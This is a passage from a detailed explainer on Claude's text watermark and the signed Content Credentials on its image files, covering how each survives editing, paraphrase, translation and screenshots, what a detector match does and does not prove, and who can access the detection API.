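A short window survives edits better, but short sequences recur more often, so repeated context masking leaves more of the text unmarked. A short window can also make the watermark's pattern easier to work out. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek and colleagues describe an extreme case, a variant that uses the same green list throughout, regardless of the preceding words. It withstands editing better but is easier to reverse-engineer.

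The formula probably overstates the damage from real editing, because people often rewrite one sentence and leave the next alone. If an editor replaces 20 consecutive tokens in a 100-token paragraph, the detector loses those 20 and the next four, so 76 positions stay readable. Scattering those 20 changes at random would leave only about 33.

### Why a long text can lose many positions

Longer texts give a detector more evidence, so they can lose more of it and still be detected. The table below shows the share of marked texts detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. It uses the earlier example of a one-round tournament with a 60–40 choice at every token, and assumes a four-token window and random changes.

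| Length | Unedited | 5% of tokens changed | 20% of tokens changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 53% | 32% | 6% |
| 400 tokens | 99.5% | 92% | 22% |
| 1,000 tokens | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 56% |

A detector needs about 1.7 times as much text to make up for a 5% change, and about nine times as much for a 20% change. Real prose allows fewer choices than this example, so the lengths would be greater, but the ratios would be the same.

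### Light edits

Anthropic writes that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely", and its help article says only that the mark "may persist through some editing". Both statements fit the calculation above, as long as the original text is fairly long.

In the research that Nemecek and colleagues reviewed, the mark stayed detectable after changes to individual tokens if enough marked tokens remained. The review gives no general figure for how many are enough, because that depends on the length of the passage and the detector's threshold.

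Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes a related watermark designed to survive editing. It includes a demonstration in which visitors can edit marked text from LLaMA-7B, an early open model, and test whether the mark remains. The detector compares the text with a secret sequence of random numbers, allowing for added or removed words. Since the random numbers don't depend on the preceding words, replacing one word doesn't spoil the scores of its neighbours.

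The demonstration estimates the chance of a false match from only 100 random comparisons, so it can't show that a false match is much rarer than one in a hundred. Dathathri and colleagues note that the Stanford method's scoring could be adapted to SynthID-Text, but they did not test the combination. Anthropic hasn't said whether its detector allows for edits.

### Excerpts mixed into other writing

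Anthropic says that text "mixed into other writing" may retain no detectable mark. Much depends on whether the detector scores the marked passage separately or averages over the whole document. In the 60–40 example, a 400-token marked passage scores 4.8 standard deviations above chance on its own. If the detector averages over the whole document, the score falls to 2.4 for a document of 1,600 tokens and 1.5 for one of 4,000.

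Sander and colleagues hid 400 tokens marked with Meta's TextSeal in a 12,000-token document. Their search for marked stretches found a match so strong that it would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The search also worked in an 8,000-token document when they split the passage into three pieces. The whole-document score was inconclusive however they arranged the pieces, because unmarked text would score that high roughly one time in ten.

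Those conditions made the mark easier to detect. Sander and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 to strengthen it, and nobody had edited the marked passages.

The same kind of search could work for SynthID-Text when the detector scores text with a plain or weighted average. Sander and colleagues argue that the search is incompatible with the trained detector, because that detector's results can't be properly corrected for testing thousands of stretches. Anthropic has not disclosed which kind of detector it uses or whether it searches within a document. A fact-checker with access to the detector could submit suspicious paragraphs separately, but each extra test adds another chance of a false match.

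### Paraphrases and summaries

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025, since updated with material from 2026) gives the most detailed figures for SynthID-Text. Its tests used texts of up to 200 tokens, generated by Gemma-2-9B with a four-token window, 30 rounds and the non-distortionary setting. Other programs then paraphrased or summarised the texts. In every test, the detector's threshold gave a false-positive rate of about 1%, measured either before any summarising or dedicated paraphrasing, or on the second model's paraphrases.

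| Change to the text | Marked texts detected before | Marked texts detected after | Unmarked texts flagged after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase by a dedicated program | 86.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Summary by a dedicated program | 86.6% | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| Paraphrase by a second language model | 82.0% | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| Paraphrase by a second language model that adds its own watermark | 82.0% | 4.8% | 0.8% |

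*The first two rows use about 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts, and the last two use 250 of each.*

The detection rates before paraphrasing are much higher than the 39% that members of the same team later reported for 200-token answers from this model. One possible reason is that the prompts came from a large collection of web text instead of a set of questions, which may have left the model more choice.

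After a second language model paraphrased the text, the detector could barely distinguish marked from unmarked passages. The model was told to keep the order of ideas, all the information and the approximate length, so the rewrite was not especially drastic.

One of the paper's examples shows why paraphrasing does so much damage. In a passage about climate change, the paraphrase turns "These gases trap heat in the atmosphere" into "These gases trap heat in the Earth's atmosphere". The first six words and the full stop before them are unchanged. But if each is one token, only "heat", "in" and "the" still have the same four tokens before them, so the detector gets usable scores from only three of the six words.

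A longer paraphrase might still be detectable. If all the texts were equally easy to mark, the table would imply that between an eighth and a quarter of the original excess survived paraphrasing. A detector would then need at least 15 times as much text to make up for the lost evidence, or around 3,000 tokens instead of 200. This is a rough estimate, and nobody has tested it on Claude.

The detector flagged 32.9% of summaries of marked text, but it also flagged 27.5% of summaries of unmarked text. Most of the apparent detections were therefore probably false, and the 32.9% doesn't mean that summaries keep the mark better. The likely cause is length, because the scores of short texts vary more by chance and the threshold had been set for longer ones. An unmarked text of 20 tokens, scored over 30 rounds, would exceed that threshold about 23% of the time. Any detector that accepts short passages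 needs a separate threshold for them.

Nemecek and colleagues propose that watermarks used in settings such as elections and education should still be detectable in at least 90% of cases after routine changes, with no more than 1% false positives. SynthID-Text fell far short of that standard in the paraphrase test. Meta's open image and video watermarks passed equivalent tests, with detection rates of at least 97.8% after compression, added noise or speed changes.

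The table's last row resembles what happens when someone pastes Claude's text into another company's chatbot and asks for a rewrite. Claude's mark largely disappears, but the second company's mark may replace it. In the experiment, the second model used a green-list watermark, and the detector for that watermark recognised it in 43.2% of the rewritten texts. If the second model adds no mark, the rewritten text may have no detectable mark.

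### Full rewrites

According to Anthropic, a complete rewrite "where every word is replaced" will remove the watermark. That is true, since no original sequence of tokens remains. The paraphrase results suggest that a text of a few hundred tokens can lose its detectable mark while many of Claude's words are still there.

Anthropic adds that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrote it, but if another AI did, the text is still AI-generated even though Claude's detector finds no watermark.

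People can also remove the mark deliberately. Theoretical work cited by Nemecek and colleagues suggests that a sufficiently capable attacker can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality.

### Translation by another tool

Translation changes nearly every token. A German version of an English paragraph may keep names and numbers, but these carry little of the mark, and the token sequences around them are new.

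Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the watermark doesn't survive translation, but they give no detection rate or text length. Anthropic says only that translated text "may not carry a detectable mark". Claude's own translations do carry the mark.

Translating the text back into English produces what is in effect a paraphrase, which would keep the mark only where several consecutive tokens happened to return unchanged. The Code of Practice lists translation into another language and back among the changes a text watermark should survive, but only as far as is technically feasible.

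### Watermarks that survive paraphrasing

Other watermarks can survive paraphrasing because they don't depend on exact words. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, explains that a watermark's robustness depends on the level at which the signal is embedded. SynthID-Text works with the probabilities of individual tokens. SemStamp puts the signal in the meaning of whole sentences, so the mark can survive a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

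Basing the mark on meaning takes more work when generating text. Sander and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because the additional model needed to represent meaning makes them harder to deploy. The survey also cites research showing that more robust watermarks are easier to misuse for false attribution. If a mark survives substantial changes, someone can alter what a passage says and still have it identified as the company's output.

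## How are images and other files from Claude marked?

Image files that Claude creates carry a signed label in their metadata, the part of a file that holds information about it. The label records that Claude made or processed the file. According to Anthropic, the picture itself doesn't change, so its pixels contain no hidden watermark. Anyone can read the label with free software, but a screenshot or an ordinary re-save can remove it.

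Adding the label makes an image file slightly larger but doesn't change its pixels. Anthropic wrote on 14 August that with the label, "Nothing in the file changes", which isn't literally true because of the added size. Some early coverage was also wrong, including SiliconANGLE's report on 11 August that Anthropic would embed an invisible watermark in both text and images.

### Which files get a label

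Anthropic's August post gives PNG, JPG and SVG as examples of supported file types. PNG and JPG (or JPEG) files store a picture as pixels, while an SVG file stores drawing instructions as text. The current help article gives only PNG and JPEG as examples, but *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the web page for Anthropic's file checker, still gives all three. The help article refers readers to a separate article, *Content Credentials on generated files*, for details.

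The examples don't show whether Claude labels PDFs and Word documents. The labelling standard supports both, and under the Code of Practice, text inside such files should have signed metadata.

Claude appears to make at least some files by using other software. PaperMtn's *Generated files*, the documentation for a third-party programming library, describes PDFs and spreadsheets as products of Claude's tool use. Claude may make charts the same way, by writing a short program that draws them, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its post how Claude produces a PNG.

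SVG is a special case because Claude can write the whole drawing as text. The text watermark could therefore leave faint traces in the drawing instructions, but these are a kind of code, where the watermark is hard to detect. Converting the drawing to pixels would remove the traces.

Claude doesn't natively generate audio or video, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, so Anthropic's announcement covers neither.

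### What a Content Credential contains

The label is a Content Credential. It follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body hosted by the Linux Foundation. Canon, Sony, Nikon and Leica have released or promised cameras that use the same standard to sign photographs as they take them, according to PhotoWorkout's *Anthropic Now Watermarks Claude's Text and Signs Its Images* (2026). A Content Credential therefore doesn't by itself show that a file was made with AI, and a reader has to look at what it records.

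C2PA (2025) divides a Content Credential into assertions, a claim and a signature.

Assertions are statements about the file. The standard defines 20 kinds and requires two of them in every label. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other contains a hash, a number calculated from the file's data. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the label matches only that exact file. The calculation leaves out the label itself, because the label has to contain the result.

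According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a label can record AI involvement in the list of actions or in a separate AI disclosure, and it can show which region of a picture AI changed. Anthropic doesn't specify in its post which of these options it uses, but anyone can check by opening a file from Claude in a C2PA tool.

The claim connects the assertions to the signer. It contains a hash of each assertion, so nobody can replace one without leaving a mismatch.

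The signer then calculates a signature from the claim using a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to create one. The public key comes with a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms who owns the key. Web browsers use the same type of certificate, X.509, to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. C2PA keeps its own list of the authorities it trusts.

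A label without a time stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. To avoid this, the signer can get a time stamp from a trusted outside service, which shows that the label existed while the certificate was still valid. The Code requires a time stamp wherever the system has access to the time.

A checker can confirm only that a label is properly formed, that nobody has tampered with it or the file, and that a trusted organisation signed it. These checks don't show that the label's assertions are true.

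### One PNG from creation to checking

Suppose a user asks Claude for a bar chart of monthly rainfall and downloads it as a PNG. Under the C2PA standard, the chart would get its label like this:

1. A program draws the chart and saves the pixels in a PNG file.
2. Anthropic's software writes the assertions, including that Claude made or processed the file. It also calculates the file's hash and adds that.
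3. The software puts a hash of each assertion into the claim and signs the claim with Anthropic's private key.
4. It inserts the finished label into the PNG, and the user downloads the file.

A newspaper later receives the chart and opens it in a C2PA checker, which works through the label in roughly the reverse order:

1. The checker tests the signature with the public key. The test fails if anyone has changed the claim.
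2. It recalculates the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim, which exposes any altered statement.
3. It recalculates the hash of the file, which exposes any change to the picture.
4. It traces the certificate back to a certificate authority and looks for that authority on C2PA's trust list.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls the result "trusted" if everything matches. If only the last step fails, the result is "valid", meaning the file and label are intact but the signer isn't on the list. Anthropic doesn't say in its post or help article whether the list covers its certificate. This matters because a forger could use a homemade certificate to sign a label naming Claude, and the label would still be "valid".

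C2PA also tests products that create or check labels and publishes the names of those that pass. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. Other products can follow the standard without being tested, but their labels may not work with every checker.

### What happens when someone changes the file

The table shows what a full C2PA check would find after different changes to the rainfall chart.

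| What someone does to the chart | What the check finds |
| --- | --- |
| Renames the file or copies it to another folder | Label intact |
| Makes one bar taller and leaves the old label in place | Label present, but the file's hash doesn't match |
| Re-saves it in a program that drops metadata | No label |
| Converts it to another format with a tool that ignores labels | No label |
| Takes a screenshot | No label |
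| Edits it in a program that supports C2PA | New label, with Claude's label in the file's history |
| Moves Claude's label to a different picture | Label present, but the file's hash doesn't match |
| Writes a new label and signs it with a homemade certificate | Valid label from an untrusted signer |

A screenshot lacks the label because the computer saves what is on the screen as a new file, without the original's metadata.

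Ordinary file handling will often remove labels by accident. Removing one on purpose is also easy, and United Nations University notes that open-source tools for this already exist. The Code bars companies that sign it from offering or promoting removal tools and requires them to prohibit deliberate removal in their terms or documentation, but these rules won't stop someone who has the file and ignores the terms.

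The websites a file passes through also affect whether its label survives. Cloudflare, which delivers images for many websites, added support for Content Credentials to its image service in early 2025 and preserves the signatures when it transforms a picture, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*. YouTube reads C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks and can label a video as AI-generated even if the uploader hasn't disclosed it.

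If every program supports the standard, a label can preserve a file's whole history. For example, if a camera signs a photograph and Claude later crops it, Claude's label can list the original photograph as its "parent". As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic has committed to keeping existing labels on files that users give Claude, as far as technically feasible. The standard also allows a label to include the user's prompt, which could reveal personal information, but Anthropic says its labels don't identify the user.

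### Anthropic's file checker

Anthropic's website has a free checker that looks for a Content Credential from Claude in a file the user selects. The checker runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device. It doesn't test text for the watermark.

If the checker finds Claude's label, Claude may have made or processed the file, but the result doesn't show who created the underlying content. A photograph that someone asked Claude to crop could produce the same result as a chart Claude made from scratch. If the checker finds no label, the file may still have come from Claude and lost its label, or it may have come from another company's AI.

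Anthropic also writes that the checker "only reads the attached credential, not the file itself". If that is literally true, the checker can't recalculate the file's hash, so it can't tell whether someone has altered the picture or attached the credential to a different one. Anthropic may only mean that the checker doesn't analyse what the picture shows. Someone who needs to rule out tampering can use a full C2PA tool, such as the free Content Credentials Verify website.

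### Where Anthropic adds labels

All 19 models in Anthropic's December table support file labels, but only on platforms where Claude can create files. Anthropic lists these platforms as the Claude apps, its own API (including Claude Platform on AWS), and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Claude Opus 3 supports file labels only on Anthropic's own products.

The list doesn't include Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, although text from supported models on both carries the watermark. A company using Claude through Google Cloud could ask for an SVG drawing, receive the drawing's code as text and save it as a file. That file would probably have no label, because the company's own software created it.

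The same probably applies when Claude writes a charting program and the user runs it on their own computer, since Anthropic's software wouldn't handle the finished PNG. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case in its help article, but it warns that some platforms, features and file types may not support every mark.

### Why anyone can read the label but not the watermark

The text watermark uses the same secret key to add the watermark and to check for it. If Anthropic published the key, anyone could use it to forge the watermark or to find and replace the words that carry it. A Content Credential uses two keys, so Anthropic can publish the checking key and keep the signing key secret. That is why Anthropic can give everyone a file checker while restricting access to its text detector.

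The label is also more precise than the watermark. Checking its signature gives a yes-or-no result, and an accidental match is too unlikely to matter. The label works equally well on small and large pictures, whereas the watermark needs a fairly long text.

Unlike a file's label, the watermark stays with the words when someone copies them out of the file. Claude's pictures have no comparable watermark, so a chart copied without its label has no mark.

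### Does a label alone satisfy the Code of Practice?

For most images, metadata alone doesn't satisfy the Code, which also requires a watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues don't consider any single existing technique good enough. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only one that meets the Code's requirements. Anthropic's labels therefore meet the metadata requirement, but the images lack the required watermark.

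The Code's list of changes that marks should survive makes the gap clearer. For images, it includes:

- screenshots and changes of file format
- compression and added noise
- cropping, rotation and mirroring
- printing and scanning

A company needs at least one of its marks to survive any given change, but it doesn't have to be the same mark each time. If an image's only mark is a metadata label, a screenshot of the image will be unmarked.

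The exceptions don't clearly cover Claude. The European Commission (2026) accepts metadata alone in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose pictures can't leave the car, but Claude's users can post their images anywhere. The Code also allows alternatives that perform at least as well, but it would be hard to argue that metadata does, because so many everyday programs remove it.

Anthropic might instead argue that some of Claude's images don't need a mark. The Commission excludes icon-sized graphics and source code, including markup languages. An SVG file is written in a markup language but viewed as a picture, so it isn't clear which rule applies. The Commission also excludes the output of simple data processing. That might cover a chart that ordinary software draws from a user's own figures, even if Claude wrote the program, but it is less likely to cover an original illustration.

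Anthropic doesn't make any of these arguments in its post or help article. The Act doesn't require two marks, so a missing watermark doesn't automatically mean Anthropic has broken the law. But Anthropic signed a Code that normally requires both, and it has publicly described only one for images.

### How OpenAI and Google combine two marks

OpenAI and Google use Content Credentials together with SynthID, whose image version hides a watermark in the pixels. Content Credentials can hold much more information than the watermark, such as which tools someone used and what edits they made, but the watermark is designed to survive a screenshot. C2PA warns that people can sometimes remove or fake watermarks.

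OpenAI has a public checker for images, audio files and PDFs that looks for both kinds of mark. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a similar service for developers that reports the label and the watermark separately for each image, so a picture that has lost its label can still test positive for SynthID. Like Anthropic's checker, OpenAI's service looks only for its own company's marks, so a negative result doesn't rule out that another company's AI made the image.

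On 14 August, the day Anthropic published its post, Google gave Gemini users a setting to remove the visible watermark from generated media. PhotoWorkout points out that SynthID and any C2PA metadata stay in the file, despite some headlines suggesting that Google was letting people remove all evidence of AI.

C2PA also recommends what it calls Durable Content Credentials. The company keeps a copy of the label, and the watermark in the pixels helps a checker find that copy if the original label is gone. A fingerprint, which is a number calculated from the picture's appearance, can also help find the copy, without adding anything to the picture. Unlike an exact hash, a fingerprint can still match after small changes, but the match is only probable.

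### When the label and the watermark disagree

Two marks on the same image can contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) considers every combination of a valid label and a detectable AI watermark. If an image has both but the label doesn't disclose that AI made it, the paper calls it an "authenticated fake."

This could happen if someone opened an AI-generated picture in an editing program that dropped the original label, then added a new one recording only the latest edits. The new label's signature would be genuine, and the watermark would still be in the pixels. Someone who checked only one of them would find nothing wrong, because the contradiction appears only when the two results are compared.

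Claude's own marks can't conflict in this way on a PNG, because Anthropic adds only the label. But a user could ask Claude to crop a picture made with Gemini, and the result might have both Claude's label and Google's watermark. Both would be correct, since Google's model made the picture and Claude processed it.

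## What does a detected mark prove, and can it identify a user?

A match means Claude was probably involved in writing a text. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or edited a person's draft, or who the user was. Anthropic says that neither the mark nor its key holds any information about users. No evidence contradicts this, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic assigns its keys.

### What a match means

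According to Anthropic, its key can be used only to estimate the likelihood that a text "was partly written by Claude". Anthropic calls a match "not fully conclusive" in its help article. Claude may have worked on someone else's text, and people may have changed the text afterwards. In the published method, inserting the word "not" into a 400-token passage spoils only five scores, so the passage could contradict what Claude wrote and still match.

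Quoting Claude can also carry the mark into another document, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) points out. If a journalist quotes a long answer from Claude in an article about chatbots, a detector might find the mark in the article.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) write in *Watermarking* that a match doesn't establish who submitted, edited or endorsed a text. Anthropic says the mark has no bearing on who owns a text or is legally responsible for it.

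### Writing, editing, proofreading and translating

When Claude proofreads a draft and returns the whole text, it generates every token again, including the ones it doesn't change. While Claude is copying, the next word is almost certain, so the watermark has nothing to influence and only the corrections can carry it.

The table applies the earlier one-round example to a 400-token text, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It treats every word Claude chose as a 60–40 choice and every copied word as certain.

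| What Claude did | Tokens Claude chose | Chance of a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the text | 400 | 99.5% |
| Translated it | 400 | up to 99.5% |
| Heavily edited it, choosing half the words | 200 | 53% |
| Lightly proofread it, changing 5% of the words | 20 | 2% |
| Nothing | 0 | 1% |

Most of these percentages are too high for real prose, where many of Claude's own words are near-certain too. A translation probably carries a slightly fainter mark than free writing, because the original text limits the choice of words.

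Light proofreading barely raises the chance of a match in a text this short. But at the same rate of corrections, a book of 100,000 tokens would score 3.8 standard deviations above chance, so a novel that Claude only proofread might well match. Anthropic says that detection of edited text depends on its length as well as on how much Claude changed.

The detector can't separate authorship from heavy editing because both can produce the same score. In the example, the half-edited draft has an average g-value of 0.56. An article that Claude wrote from scratch would have the same average if only half of its tokens offered a real choice and facts or grammar settled the rest. In both cases half the tokens carry no mark, and the g-values don't show whether a person wrote those tokens or Claude had no alternative.

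A match on text that a person wrote and Claude heavily edited or translated is not technically a false positive, because the watermark is there. But it is a mistake to treat the match as proof that Claude was the author. A detector's false-positive rate doesn't count such mistakes, because operators measure it on text with no watermark. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then edited, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how often Claude's detector flags such text.

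This could cause disputes at work. Critics have warned of problems where contracts ban the use of AI, according to Renascence's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026). If a contract bans only AI-written text, a freelancer who had Claude tighten a finished draft might not have broken the contract, but the detector could still find the watermark.

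Even a perfect detector would not show how much a person contributed intellectually, which is what many editors and teachers care about. Writing about academic publishing, Earp and three colleagues argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026) that the presence of AI-influenced text may correlate poorly with that contribution. A researcher might spend years on an experiment, write detailed notes and have Claude turn them into a paper, which would carry the mark throughout. Another might ask Claude for an argument and put it into their own words, leaving no mark. An editor who relied on the detector would underestimate the first researcher's contribution and overestimate the second's.

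### What no match means

Failing to find Claude's mark in a text doesn't show that a person wrote it. Delbianco and colleagues note that another company's model may have written the text, the provider may never have marked it, or it may have lost its mark.

Text from another company's model scores at chance under Claude's key, just as human writing does, even if it carries that company's watermark. Checking every company's detector would narrow the possible sources, but the text could still come from an open model that someone runs at home without a watermark.

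A student accused of using AI can't clear their name by showing that no watermark was detected, and a publisher can't use that result to certify that a manuscript is human work.

### Why the share of marked texts matters

How much a match proves also depends on what share of the tested texts are marked. Suppose someone tests 1,000 texts with a detector that catches 59% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, the rates from the Nemecek test of SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B for 400-token passages.

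If 100 of the 1,000 texts are marked, the detector flags 59 of them. It also flags 9 of the 900 unmarked texts, so 59 of its 68 flags, or about 87%, are correct. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of marked texts.

| Marked texts among the 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Marked texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 295 | 5 | 98% | 205 |
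| 100 | 59 | 9 | 87% | 41 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 37% | 4.1 |

With only 10 marked texts, most of the flags are wrong, even though the detector is as accurate as before. A flag makes the odds that a text is marked 59 times higher, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. That is strong evidence if there was already good reason to suspect Claude's involvement, but much weaker if someone is scanning a large pile of texts in which Claude's are rare.

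The detector also misses marked texts. In the top row, where half the texts are marked, 205 of the 700 texts it doesn't flag, or 29%, carry the mark.

A stricter threshold makes flags much more reliable when marked texts are rare. Suppose it cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% but left the detector catching only 20% of marked texts. If 10 of the 1,000 texts were marked, about 95% of flags would be right.

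Nemecek and colleagues note that OpenAI raised the problem of scale in 2024, when it explained why it was withholding its own text watermark. A university that tests 200,000 unmarked essays a year at a false-positive rate of 1% will wrongly flag about 2,000 of them. At the same rate, a student who submits 40 unmarked essays during a degree has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

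Testing a flagged essay again doesn't help, because the detector will recompute the same g-values. Other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student about the essay, does help.

Anthropic hasn't published its error rates, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for Claude. Its detector may be more accurate or less accurate than the one in the example.

### Who can use the detection API

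Anthropic opened its text detector to some outsiders at the start of September, according to Renascence. In early December the API was still in private preview. Anthropic lists these eligible groups:

- regulators and law enforcement
- media organisations and fact-checkers
- independent researchers and educational organisations
- civil society groups in the EU
- selected businesses that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act

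Applicants register their interest through an online form. Anthropic plans to widen access but has given no date, and it doesn't explain in its help article how it vets applicants. For comparison, Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, for a portal that checks images, audio and video, requires applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to use a corporate email address.

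Researchers haven't always been able to get access to the API. Desyatirikov didn't have it for the outside audit of Claude's watermark published in November.

Anthropic hasn't said whether the API returns a probability, a yes or no, or a third answer for unclear cases. It also hasn't published a minimum text length or a threshold.

The Code of Practice gives some idea of what a detection result will contain. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, it must indicate which kind of mark it relies on, as far as technically feasible. Users must also be able to download a digitally signed record of the test, containing a hash of the submitted text, the detector's identity and the time. A company may also report how much of the text its AI generated and where, though a text watermark would allow only a rough estimate.

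The Code also requires a company to treat the text that people submit as sensitive, delete it immediately after the test and keep no verbatim copy. The company may use the text for other purposes only in limited cases, such as preventing abuse of the service.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) points out that the Code sets no limit on the number of free requests for approved public-interest groups. This makes mass scanning cheap for the kind of institution that might test thousands of mostly unmarked essays.

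### Should everyone be able to run the test?

The Code normally requires a public detector for content that the public may see, but it exempts free-form text because the results may be misleading or have low confidence. An angry reader might post a screenshot of a false match without checking for the other evidence a fact-checker may know to look for.

*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to limit access to a detector. Anyone with unrestricted access could remove the mark by editing a text and retesting it until the match disappears. The paper's example is an influencer who publishes AI-written medical or financial advice. Keeping the detector private makes this harder but doesn't prevent removal, because a paraphrase can erase the mark without a detector. Testing against a detector helps someone find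 the smallest edit that works.

Approved users can misuse a detector too. Huang and colleagues describe a compliance team that is allowed to check a company's published reports but also runs the test on employees' internal documents. They propose detection keys that work only on certain kinds of text, such as papers in one subject area, so that all other text looks unmarked to the person holding the key. They have built a prototype. Anthropic doesn't mention a comparable restriction in its help article.

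The strongest argument for wider access is that people who are wrongly flagged may be unable to test the detector themselves. A university can apply to use the API, but a student can't unless they qualify in some other role. If the university gets a match on the student's essay, the student can't repeat the test, try it on their earlier work or see how it handles similar essays. Nemecek and colleagues object that Anthropic sets the detector's threshold, decides who may use it and settles disputes about its results.

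The hash in a signed record would let the student confirm that the university tested the essay they submitted, but it wouldn't show whether the match was a coincidence.

Letting the detector answer "inconclusive" could also make wider access to it safer. Delbianco and colleagues propose comparing each text's score with two sets of samples, one marked and one unmarked. The detector reports a match only if the score is unusual for unmarked text and normal for marked text. If the score fits both sets, or neither, the result is inconclusive. The operator sets one limit on false accusations and another on missed marks. These limits hold only if the samples resemble the texts that people submit, which is hard to ensure for partly rewritten essays. In Delbianco and colleagues' simulation, a text of around 200 tokens could be too short for a firm answer after ordinary editing.

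Another option is a watermark that anyone can check with a public key but only the company can add. Nemecek and colleagues cite research on such schemes. They would solve the student's problem, but they would also let anyone keep editing a text and testing it until the mark is gone. For Claude's existing watermark, Anthropic could instead offer the public a small number of tests per person. A student could then check an essay, but removing the mark by trial and error would be slower. The Code already encourages companies to use such limits against attacks.

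In any case, the Code allows restricted access only temporarily, although it sets no end date.

### A mark with a message and a mark without one

The published version of SynthID-Text is a zero-bit watermark, which means it carries no message. Its detector can measure only how well a text fits the key. A multi-bit watermark also carries a payload, a short message that could contain a model's version number, the time of writing or an account number.

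*MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same kind of tournament can carry a payload. To write a 1, the software uses the normal g-values. To write a 0, it subtracts each g-value from one. The g-values for "overcast" in the earlier tournament would change from 1, 0 and 1 to 0, 1 and 0. The detector scores the text both ways and checks which version has a surplus of ones. For a longer message, the software assigns different tokens to different bits.

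The swapped g-values are as random as the originals, so the payload doesn't change the model's probabilities on average. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the quality of Claude's writing whether its watermark contained a message.

A payload does need more text. A 32-bit message can distinguish about 4.3 billion accounts. Spreading it over 400 tokens leaves 12 or 13 tokens per bit, and in the one-round 60–40 example the detector would misread about a fifth of the bits. A company could recover the message from longer texts or by adding error correction, but a short email would probably not reveal an account number.

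Anthropic says nobody could recover information about a user, their organisation or their chats from the watermark or its key.

### Could separate keys identify a customer?

A company could trace a text to a customer without embedding a payload by giving each customer a different key. It would test the text with every key and see which one matched. The text would carry an ordinary zero-bit watermark, and the company would identify the customer from its own list of who has which key.

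With a million customers and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 10,000 keys would match an unmarked text by chance. To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, the company would have to lower the rate for each key to about one in 100 million. In the 60–40 example, keeping a 99.5% chance of a match would then take about 1,140 tokens instead of 400. But if investigators already suspected a customer, they would need to test only that customer's key and could use the ordinary threshold.

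There is no evidence that Anthropic uses separate keys for different customers. It refers to "our key" in the singular, and it denies that either the mark or the key identifies users. Taken literally, that denial rules out separate keys, since a customer's own key would reveal whose text it was.

Outsiders can't confirm this, however. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no external test can distinguish a shared key from separate keys for each customer. Even if two test accounts shared a key, other accounts might not. Settling the question would take an independent audit of Anthropic's key management.

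Anthropic might also use different keys for different models or periods. A match could then narrow down which Claude model generated the text, or when, without identifying the user.

### What the mark can reveal about a known author

The watermark can't identify who wrote an anonymous letter, but most documents already have a name on them, and in those it may reveal that the named person used Claude. Huang and colleagues warn that someone with a detector could scan a person's public posts, work out which topics they rely on AI for, and use this to target them with phishing or damage their reputation.

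The burden may also fall more heavily on people who are not native English speakers. Nemecek and colleagues recount that OpenAI worried about this in 2024 because these people depend more on AI for help with their writing. Claude's detector ignores style, but someone who writes in Polish and has Claude translate the result will produce marked text every time, while a native English speaker with the same ideas may not need Claude.

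Anthropic's assurance covers only the watermark and its key. Any AI company that stores chats could search them for a passage, with or without a watermark, and find the account it came from. If a company logs its models' output to help recognise it later, the Code requires the company to delete the logs once they have served their purpose and to let users control what it keeps and for how long.

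## Can anyone outside Anthropic check that the watermark works as described?

Outsiders can check only part of it. Anyone can confirm that Claude's text contains no hidden characters, but testing the text's quality or the watermark's resistance to editing requires Anthropic's help, and checking how the company handles its keys would take an independent auditor. The first outside audit of Claude found a pattern in its word choices that most likely comes from the watermark, although the audit's planned analysis was inconclusive.

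### Which statements outsiders can test

Nemecek and colleagues sort the claims people made in August about the watermark by what it would take to settle them. This table applies their scheme to Anthropic's assurances.

| Anthropic's statement | What would settle it | Who could do that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are no hidden characters | Inspecting replies one character at a time | Anyone |
| The mark uses no extra tokens | Comparing a reply with the token count Anthropic reports | Anyone with API access |
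| Readers can't tell marked text from unmarked | Blind comparisons of matched replies, with and without the mark | Outsiders, if Anthropic supplies the replies |
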